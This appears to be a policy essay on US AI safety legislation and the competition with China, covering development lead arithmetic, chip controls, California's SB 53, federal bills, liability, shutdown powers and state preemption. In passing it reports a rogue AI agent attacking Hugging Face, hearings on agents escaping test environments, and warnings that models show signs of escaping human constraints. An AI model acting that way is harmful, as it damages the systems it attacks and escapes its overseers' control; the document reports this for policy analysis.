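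Then in September 2026, Altman agreed with Dario Amodei that companies should improve their models more slowly. He has changed his position so often that senators would learn more from the number of weeks a particular law would add to OpenAI's testing than from his general opinion of regulation.

### How much of the lead a rule uses up

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. If the lead is six months, a rule that delays the release of every new American model by one month reduces it to five. The loss doesn't grow with each release, as long as companies keep working on their next models while they wait.

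A rule that slows the research itself reduces the American lead more. If American companies progressed 20% more slowly than Chinese ones, China would close the six-month gap in two and a half years. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested a measure of this kind to senators in September 2026. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each devote about half of their computing to AI research and development, and said that cutting this to 10%, for example, would significantly slow the automation of research. Kokotajlo described the two companies as racing each other. A law that bound both would keep either from overtaking the other by ignoring the limit, but it wouldn't bind a company in China.

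Legislators and presidents sometimes apply the China argument to rules that would hardly slow anyone. In 2026 Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed a similar order setting up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

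### Warner's case for leading in security

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the United States to win the AI competition with China and thinks safeguards can help. But he opposes some restrictions. When Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until AI safeguards were in place, Warner called the idea "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge, according to Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026).

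Senator Warner's plan, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), includes mandatory security testing for the most advanced models and stronger protection against foreign theft of AI technology. He told the Senate that the country had to lead "not only in capability, but in security". If a foreign government steals a model's weights, it gets the benefit of years of American work at once. Securing the weights properly is expensive and somewhat inconvenient for a company, but it protects the country's lead.

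Warner also argued that people will choose the models they trust most, but the evidence is mixed. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Sam Bresnick says businesses choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and use Chinese models for routine analysis. So trust can win some customers, but a safety certificate won't make an expensive model the obvious choice for routine work.

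He also gives a political reason. In February 2026 he warned that if the gains from AI are not widely shared, populists on the left and right "will come and shut down that innovation" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Moderate rules now might prevent much harsher ones after an accident. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much public anger a particular rule would avert.

Safeguards can also damage an American lead if officials impose them without warning. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that forced Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Warner and four other Democratic senators complained in August that such unpredictable decisions would push customers towards foreign models, including Chinese ones. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Warner's office described the administration's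 standards for judging a model's risk as opaque. Brad Smith of Microsoft had told the 2025 hearing that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely would win the race. If he is right, a sudden shutdown could reduce the lead more than a month of testing announced in advance.

Warner hasn't persuaded Cruz, who blocked an AI safety bill on 29 September 2026 by objecting when Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

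### Would China slow down?

The next day, at the hearing on rogue AI agents, senators argued about how China would behave. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China didn't adopt similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Liu reported that Ruben Gallego then asked why a country that had "severely restricted the internet and social media" would let AI agents operate unchecked in an economy and society it controls so closely.

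Ernst and Gallego could both be right. China might refuse to stop developing AI and still keep its agents under tight control. Ernst wanted stronger safeguards alongside continued development, so her objection to a pause doesn't rule out testing or monitoring.

Existing Chinese rules give Gallego some support. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to undergo security assessments and register with the authorities. According to Legal Tech Monitor (2026), Warner, a critic of Beijing, said China had "probably one of the most thought-out" frameworks for the use of AI at home, though he thought it went too far. But these rules mostly concern political content. An official who checks that a chatbot won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre learns very little about whether an AI agent inside a laboratory can escape its test environment. The Chinese government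 could also restrict products for the public and exempt its armed forces.

Chinese officials have since begun to write about the dangers that worry American safety researchers. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that a runaway increase in AI's abilities could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*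 (2026).

Publishing a warning in a party journal requires no sacrifice, and Beijing would benefit if Americans became frightened and slowed down alone. None of these statements commits China to a pause, but they make it hard to argue that China's leaders are indifferent to the danger or unaware of it. Better evidence would be a Chinese company delaying a valuable model because it had failed a safety test, or inspectors gaining access to a Chinese laboratory.

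### A pause and a security test in one table

The table uses invented scores to show why the kind of safeguard matters. Each pair gives the result for the United States and then for China, compared with neither country acting. Higher scores are better.

| Who acts | A long pause | Security testing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only the United States | −3, +7 | +2, +2 |
| Only China | +7, −3 | +2, +2 |
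| Both | +4, +4 | +4, +4 |

The numbers for a pause are based on the assumption that when either country pauses, each gains 2 points from the lower risk of a disaster that could spread across borders, and the one that pauses loses 5 points of advantage to its rival. A country that pauses alone therefore ends up at −3 and its rival at +7. The United States does better by continuing whether China continues (0 instead of −3) or pauses (+7 instead of +4). China faces the same choice, so both continue and end up at 0, although each would have had +4 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Peters described.

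Security testing takes much less time and mostly protects the country that does it. The tester gains 3 points from fewer accidents and thefts at home but gives up 1 point of advantage to its rival, which also gains 1 point from the lower risk of an accident that spreads. The United States now does better by testing whether China tests (+4 instead of +2) or not (+2 instead of 0), so it can justify the rule without a treaty or any trust in Beijing. China has the same reason to test its own models, which is roughly Gallego's point.

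A country gains by acting alone when it benefits more from a safeguard than it loses in competitive advantage. Legislators can disagree about the numbers for a given rule, and a slow, badly run testing scheme could reduce the country's advantage by 5 points instead of 1. But "China won't do it" is a decisive objection only to measures that would lose the United States more in advantage than it would gain from them.

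The table also shows why an agreement on a long pause would be valuable but hard to keep. Each country could gain 3 more points by secretly breaking it, so both would want a way to check compliance, such as inspecting data centres. The two governments agreed in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI. In September, a week before their leaders were due to meet, *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asked whether the two countries could agree on guardrails against the biggest risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. If he is right, a lead is useful in negotiations, but China would have little reason to sign a deal that kept it in second place.

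### Computing power and copying

Even if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China still needs the means to overtake, and its main shortage is computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

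The gap in chip production is even wider. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as many. These figures somewhat overstate China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also use foreign chips that they buy legally, rent abroad or obtain from smugglers. But executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said that a lack of advanced chips holds them back.

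China's companies trail by only months despite having so few chips. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quoted an unnamed American official who said the US government considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

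Copying helps a company catch up much more than it helps it overtake, since the copy learns from a model that already exists. It also means that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies, as Kokotajlo suggested to the senators, according to LaCasse. Suppose the two countries' developers now progress at the same pace, and the Chinese owe half of their progress to copying. If American progress fell by 20%, Chinese progress would then fall by about 10%, and a six-month American lead would last five years, rather than the two and a half it would last if Chinese progress didn't slow. If copying explains only a tenth of Chinese progress, the lead would last less than three years. Legislators therefore need better evidence on how much copying contributes before they can say how a slowdown would affect the American lead.

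Some safeguards would make copying harder. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told one of its subcommittees in June 2026 that much more needed to be done to stop foreign companies from distilling American models. He also worried that a copy can have the original's abilities without its safety protections. A developer that watches for customers sending millions of suspicious queries protects both the public and its own lead.

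A shortage of chips would still matter if a Chinese model became as good as the best American one, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them. A developer that can run 100,000 copies of a model can do much more research, or mount a much larger cyberattack, than a rival that can run only 5,000 copies of an equally good one.

### Is a Chinese lead worse than a disaster?

Cruz told Fox Business that losing the AI race to China would be "catastrophic" (*China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*). He expects the winner's values to shape AI around the world, and in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* he says a victorious China would make AI a tool for "global surveillance and control". This is a serious fear, because the Chinese government already uses AI to watch its own citizens.

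Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, accepted at the 2025 hearing that there was a race but said "we need to understand what we're racing for". He wanted American values to prevail, Brown (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*. Murphy went further, writing that the industry's warning about losing to China "feels correct on its face", but that if companies got their way the country would probably end up with neither the jobs nor American standards for AI. Both senators want the United States ahead, but they differ from Cruz over whether a lead won without safeguards would bring the benefits he wants.

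Legislators can weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of a Chinese lead with the same break-even method they might use for economic costs. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point but raises the chance of a Chinese lead by five points. The rule is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than five times as bad as a Chinese lead. A legislator who has human extinction in mind will easily accept that it would be, but one who has a $1 billion cyberattack in mind will not, and would be right to prefer keeping the lead.

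If people lose control of a very capable AI system, it will matter little whether an American or Chinese company built it. Supporters of racing reply that Chinese developers might be more careless, so an American lead makes AI safer. That would be a good argument if American companies used their lead to be careful. But if they cut safeguards to stay ahead, they give up some of the safety the lead was supposed to provide.

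Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that even a six-day lead over China in AI models could help Americans find vulnerabilities in their own systems and start fixing them, while China could exploit those vulnerabilities if it had the same lead. Six days is very little time for a water utility with one computer technician, so Mast has good reason to want a longer lead. But his plan works only if the developer gives defenders access to the model before attackers can get it, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer would therefore have to use part of the lead for safety by delaying the release of a finished product.

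### Chip controls and safety rules together

Export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. They can lengthen the American lead in AI without delaying any American developer, so some people think they would let the United States adopt safety rules and still keep its lead. If controls added three months to the lead and a testing rule took away one, the United States would be two months further ahead than with neither.

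Many legislators support both because they think AI is too powerful to leave to companies that profit from selling as much of it as possible, whether to Chinese firms or American teenagers. *US Senate Hearing Highlights AI Race With China, Bipartisan Concerns* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties discussed tightening the chip controls and warned that the country could lose its edge unless it strengthened AI safeguards. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act to put American buyers of advanced chips ahead of Chinese ones, and the Senate passed it as an amendment. Warren's reason, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren*, is that small businesses and start-ups shouldn't have to wait behind China's technology giants.

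Chipmakers have the most to lose from the controls. Nvidia said that restrictions announced in April 2025 would cost it $5.5 billion, and AMD expected to lose $1.5 billion in revenue. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told the Commerce Committee that countries unable to get American technology would buy from other suppliers, whose products would then improve with use. Cruz and Cantwell had urged the Biden administration not to adopt a rule restricting chip exports to more than 100 countries. Cantwell still wanted checks to stop chips sold to a country such as Malaysia from reaching China.

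Su's warning has some support. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, so it is hard to say how much they sped up its development. Smuggling also weakens the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Chip controls also do not stop a company from distilling an American model over the internet.

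Legislators who reject a safety test because they think a Chinese lead would be catastrophic should, by the same reasoning, accept $1.5 billion in lost sales to prevent that lead, unless they agree with Su that the controls will backfire. Others support controls to gain time for safety work. Controls may give the country three more months, but they don't require developers to spend that time on testing. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other, and each could use the three months to build a stronger model.

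## Turning the judgement into law

Legislators who agree that AI needs safeguards can still write very different laws. They have to decide which companies a bill covers, what those companies must do before releasing a model, who pays for damage, whether officials can shut a model down, and whether states can set stricter rules. Each decision increases either someone's costs or the danger someone faces.

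### What California gave up

California's legislators have weighed catastrophic AI risk against economic gain in two bills. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have limited what developers could release. SB 53, enacted in 2025, mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
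| Shutdown | Developers must be able to switch off models they control | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The release ban was the most important provision of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have argued in court that a company's precautions were inadequate. Under SB 53, the attorney general can act against a company that publishes no safety plan, misleads the public about its plan or fails to follow it, but not against one whose plan is weak. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. Publishing the plans discourages this, because customers and journalists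 can compare them. However, the risk of embarrassment is a much less reliable way to make companies take precautions than a court order.

The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have had to pay up to $50 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of yearly sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year.

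In return, California got a law that is in force, with compulsory incident reports and legal protection for employees who warn about serious dangers. Nobody knows whether Newsom would have signed something stricter. The final bill lacked even the outside audits that Senator Scott Wiener had agreed to add to SB 53. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* says the 2024 veto of SB 1047 was widely seen as a way to protect OpenAI. OpenAI opposed the bill, but so did prominent California Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, so it is hard to tell how much the company's opposition mattered.

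Other states have since built on the compromise. California, New York and Illinois now all have frontier laws based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Illinois added the outside audits that California had dropped. New York's law lets officials write further rules, so they can tighten some requirements without a new vote (New York State Senate). SB 53 itself leaves much undecided, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it will affect how governments regulate AI across the United States and abroad.

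### Seven federal proposals

Members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from public safety plans to an outright ban. The table shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who bears most of the cost | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require federal testing before release | Developers of the most advanced models, and taxpayers, who fund the tests | In the Senate since September 2025, with no vote |
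| Obernolte–Trahan draft (Great American AI Act) | Require safety plans and outside checks; block state laws on AI development for three years | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Published in June as a draft; the FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act | Require reports, audits and outside verification; allow emergency orders; block similar state laws | Frontier developers, with more duties for bigger ones | In House committees; revised version on the way |
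| SAFE AI Act | Require safety plans, incident reports and outside checks; allow emergency orders; let states go further | Frontier developers, which may also face stricter state rules | Draft text published on 2 December |
| Kill switch bill | Require an off switch; let the government shut down or restrict risky models | AI companies, and customers who lose a service | In the House since July |
| Hawley's liability plan | Make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment | Whoever acted recklessly | Announced in September |
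| Sanders–Casar ban | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | AI developers, and everyone who would have gained from newer models | Unveiled in September |

None of the seven had become law. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Several sponsors are already preparing new versions. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, which carries congressional press releases. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the relevant committees, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan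 AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

The Sanders–Casar bill gives the most weight to catastrophe. Its pause would delay every benefit of more advanced models, whereas a testing rule would delay only those held up by a particular test. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that this would criminalise some AI already in use. If so, the bill would impose large costs even if nobody came close to building superintelligence.

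### Which companies a bill covers

A narrow bill spares small companies but may miss a dangerous one. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding duties as a developer grows, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Test for inclusion | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
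| Large frontier | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Keep a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

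Because the FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, it treats some companies as large that the older laws treat as small. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion, spent $2 billion of it on AI and sold $60 million worth of services. Its revenue is well below the $500 million line in SB 53 and the June draft, but it counts as large under the FRONTIER Act.

But a company has to meet both tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion trying to build superintelligence but had no revenue would not have to write a safety plan or pay for an audit. If it never released a model, it would not have to publish a report on one either. It would still have to report serious incidents, and officials could issue an emergency order against it. This gap matters because Daniel Kokotajlo's account of how a disaster might happen begins with AI systems working inside a company, before any customer sees them.

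The bill also allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must consider advances in efficiency when reviewing them. But if developers learn to train a dangerous model with a tenth of today's computing, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to pass another law. Raising thresholds protects smaller companies as frontier training becomes more common, but a legislator worried about catastrophe would want the official to be able to lower them too.

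### Disclosure, verification and testing

A disclosure rule restricts companies the least because they keep the final decision about release. An audit makes disclosure more trustworthy. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own plan. A company could pass by following a poor plan, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans.

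For the very largest developers, the bill also calls for a judgement on whether their precautions are sufficient. Licensed private groups called independent verification organisations would make this judgement, with access to the company's unredacted records. They would assess whether a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", considering the size and probability of each. The bill would thus write the trade-off between growth and catastrophe into law.

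Suppose a model is worth $40 billion a year to the public and brings a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The average loss is $10 billion a year, so the benefits outweigh it. If the chance were 5%, the average loss would be $50 billion a year, and the developer would have to reduce the risk. A verifier may find the chance much harder to estimate than this example suggests. Two verifiers could differ as widely as the two imaginary senators who started from Kokotajlo's forecast, and a developer would prefer to hire the one with the lower estimate.

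The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary would have to approve each verifier's methods in advance, and could revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended a proper fix that the company ignored. Verifiers would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on that independence every year.

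Even with better estimates, the definition would let a company skip precautions that are well worth their cost. In the example, the model passes at a 1% risk because its benefits already outweigh the danger, even if the company could halve that risk for $50 million. That precaution would prevent an average loss of $5 billion a year, a hundred times its cost. Courts often treat such cases differently. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Legislators could add a similar test to the bill, or the Under Secretary might require cheap precautions through the minimum standards.

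Industry groups have objected to outside verification for other reasons. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, said the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could endanger trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The risk is real, since a spy could steal a company's security plans from the verifier. The FRONTIER Act lets companies remove sensitive details from what they publish, but the verifier would still see them.

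A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has experts on some of the worst possible misuses. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so it is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing.

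The incidents covered by the tests would include a loss of control and a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets, Roll Call reported. Engineers can't test for harm to the labour market the way they can test whether an agent escapes from a sealed computer. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. The programme would have to develop options for superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to the bill's text as the U.S. Senate received it.

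In September 2026 another group of senators considered a "duty of care", a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking such steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. A duty of care adapts well as technology changes, because the law doesn't have to list every precaution. But a company must first decide for itself which steps are reasonable, and it can't be sure that officials will agree.

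Safety groups wanted the government to make that decision. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to do more. The groups called these measures the minimum they would expect, though a senator who needs 60 votes might treat them as a starting point for negotiation. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had reported the week before that senators disagreed about how far to go. By 24 September, some of them were working on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

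### Who pays for damage

Liability lets companies choose their own precautions but makes them pay if they choose badly. Hawley announced a liability bill on 29 September 2026, the day before his hearing on rogue agents. He compared AI to any other product and said that if a recklessly made system crashed a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Users would also be liable if they deployed a system recklessly.

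How much this changes depends on what the injured hospital has to prove. Under a recklessness standard, it must show that the developer knew of a serious danger and ignored it. Negligence is easier to prove, because the hospital only has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it has to show that the system caused the damage, and the developer's care doesn't matter.

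Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, urged senators at the hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. Strict liability would make a company count the harm to outsiders when deciding whether to release a model, but it could also discourage useful products. If a medical model prevented $10 billion of harm but caused $1 billion, its developer might have to pay the $1 billion while collecting only a small part of the benefit in fees. The company might then withdraw the model, even though patients would be better off with it.

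Ohm also thought that existing law could do much of what was needed, including state tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Many states already let people sue for negligence, so Hawley's standard would leave victims worse off if it replaced those claims, but not if it only added a federal one. The final wording would have to make clear which it did.

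Criminal law is hard to apply to AI agents because hacking laws often require prosecutors to prove intent, and Ohm noted that legislators wrote this requirement with people in mind. Hawley wants to make clear that criminal penalties apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have told its agents to break into Hugging Face, so that kind of incident would probably fall under the plan's civil rules on reckless design.

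A victim also needs evidence to win a lawsuit, and the developer usually holds it. Marius Hobbhahn told the senators that companies should preserve their agents' written reasoning, which a hospital's lawyers could use in court. Disclosure rules and liability therefore work better together than alone.

Even strict liability can't make a company pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Legislators could require insurance, which would at least make developers pay regularly for the risk they create. But an insurer would struggle to price a disaster that has never happened, and couldn't cover a loss that large either.

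### Emergency shutdown

Lawsuits come too late to stop an attack in progress. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has several limits:

- The secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary finding. It expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
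- A final order needs a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only after a fresh finding.
- The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.
- A company that disobeys can face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation is a crime.

These limits protect a company from losing months of sales to a mistaken or political decision. They also require each order to state the conditions for lifting it, so the company knows how to get its model back online. That would have helped Anthropic when the Commerce Department forced two of its models offline in June 2026. After that incident, LawAI, a legal think tank, argued that the government needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with such risks. It called the June draft the best attempt so far, but thought Congress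 should not pass it without stronger federal powers and narrower limits on the states.

The response could still be too slow. A verifier that discovers an imminent danger has up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. The attack on Hugging Face was over within five days, so a referral made at the deadline could have arrived after most of the damage was done. The secretary could act before the referral only if someone else, such as the developer, reported the danger.

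The kill switch bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a switch that a person can activate to stop a model (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). An order to stop a model is of little use if the company has no quick way to obey it, which the switch would provide. Neither the switch nor an order would stop downloaded copies of a model.

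An emergency power can also weaken the government if the bill creating it removes the alternatives. Federal officials could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk only under the FRONTIER Act. This would prevent agencies from improvising, but if the Act's conditions proved too strict, officials could not use another law for the same purpose.

Anthropic faced a similar objection in October 2026, after Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it arguably made preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company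 had called for regulation for years, but legislators could have learned more about whether it would accept strict rules from its draft than from that general support.

### The fight over preemption

A company that has to follow a federal safety law will usually ask Congress to block similar state laws in return. Some Republicans first tried to block the state laws without offering a federal one. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz then tied the measure to federal money for the states. He later agreed on a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support the next day. On 1 July the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

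That vote makes senators look more united than they were. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the measure. Cruz had led the effort to pass it, but he voted to remove it because by then it was going to fail. Some senators objected to any ban, while others objected to one that removed state protections for children and artists without replacing them. The second group might still support preemption as part of a federal law.

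Republicans tried again that November to stop states enforcing their AI laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to do this through the yearly defence bill but dropped the idea, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reported. President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that December. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but it can't repeal them.

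The White House gave its reasoning in its March 2026 framework, which calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and protect children. The interstate argument is strongest for frontier models, which a developer trains once and sells everywhere. If California makes a developer delay a model, people in Ohio may have to wait too, though they can't vote for California's legislators.

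Trahan and her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, tried to find a compromise. Their draft of June 2026 would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on the use of AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards.

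Brad Carson, who leads ARI, said the draft would turn the current floor on state law into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk but thought the protection too weak to justify overriding the states. The three-year limit partly addresses their objections, because Congress would have to renew the deal or let it lapse. But AI changes quickly, and a gap discovered six months after the law took effect could remain for another two and a half years unless Congress fixed it.

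The FRONTIER Act is narrower. The only new state duties it would block are those on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws, so the hospital in Hawley's example could probably still sue under state law. But the July summary gives no end date for the block, and it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as targets. The bill aims to prevent a patchwork of state regulations, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

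The SAFE AI Act's sponsors chose the opposite rule. Jacobs called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for her state to set its own safeguards. Companies would have to watch for stricter rules in 50 states, a burden the FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid. That burden could grow quickly if states required different tests of the same model.

Legislators can compare what a preemption clause takes away with what the rest of the bill provides. The FRONTIER Act would give Illinois residents roughly the audits they already have, and add verification and emergency orders. They would lose the chance for their own legislature to respond to the next incident before Congress does. That exchange is much easier to accept for someone who expects Congress to update the law promptly than for someone who doubts it will, given that Congress has failed to pass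 such a law since 2023.

### What 24 experts expected

In January and February 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy which measures might reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately over several rounds and can reconsider after seeing how the group answered. The experts rated 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that they were not very optimistic about any of them:

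| More promising | Least promising |
|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | Mandatory audits |
| Voluntary safety standards | Government restrictions on who may develop or use AI |
| | Mandatory safety standards |

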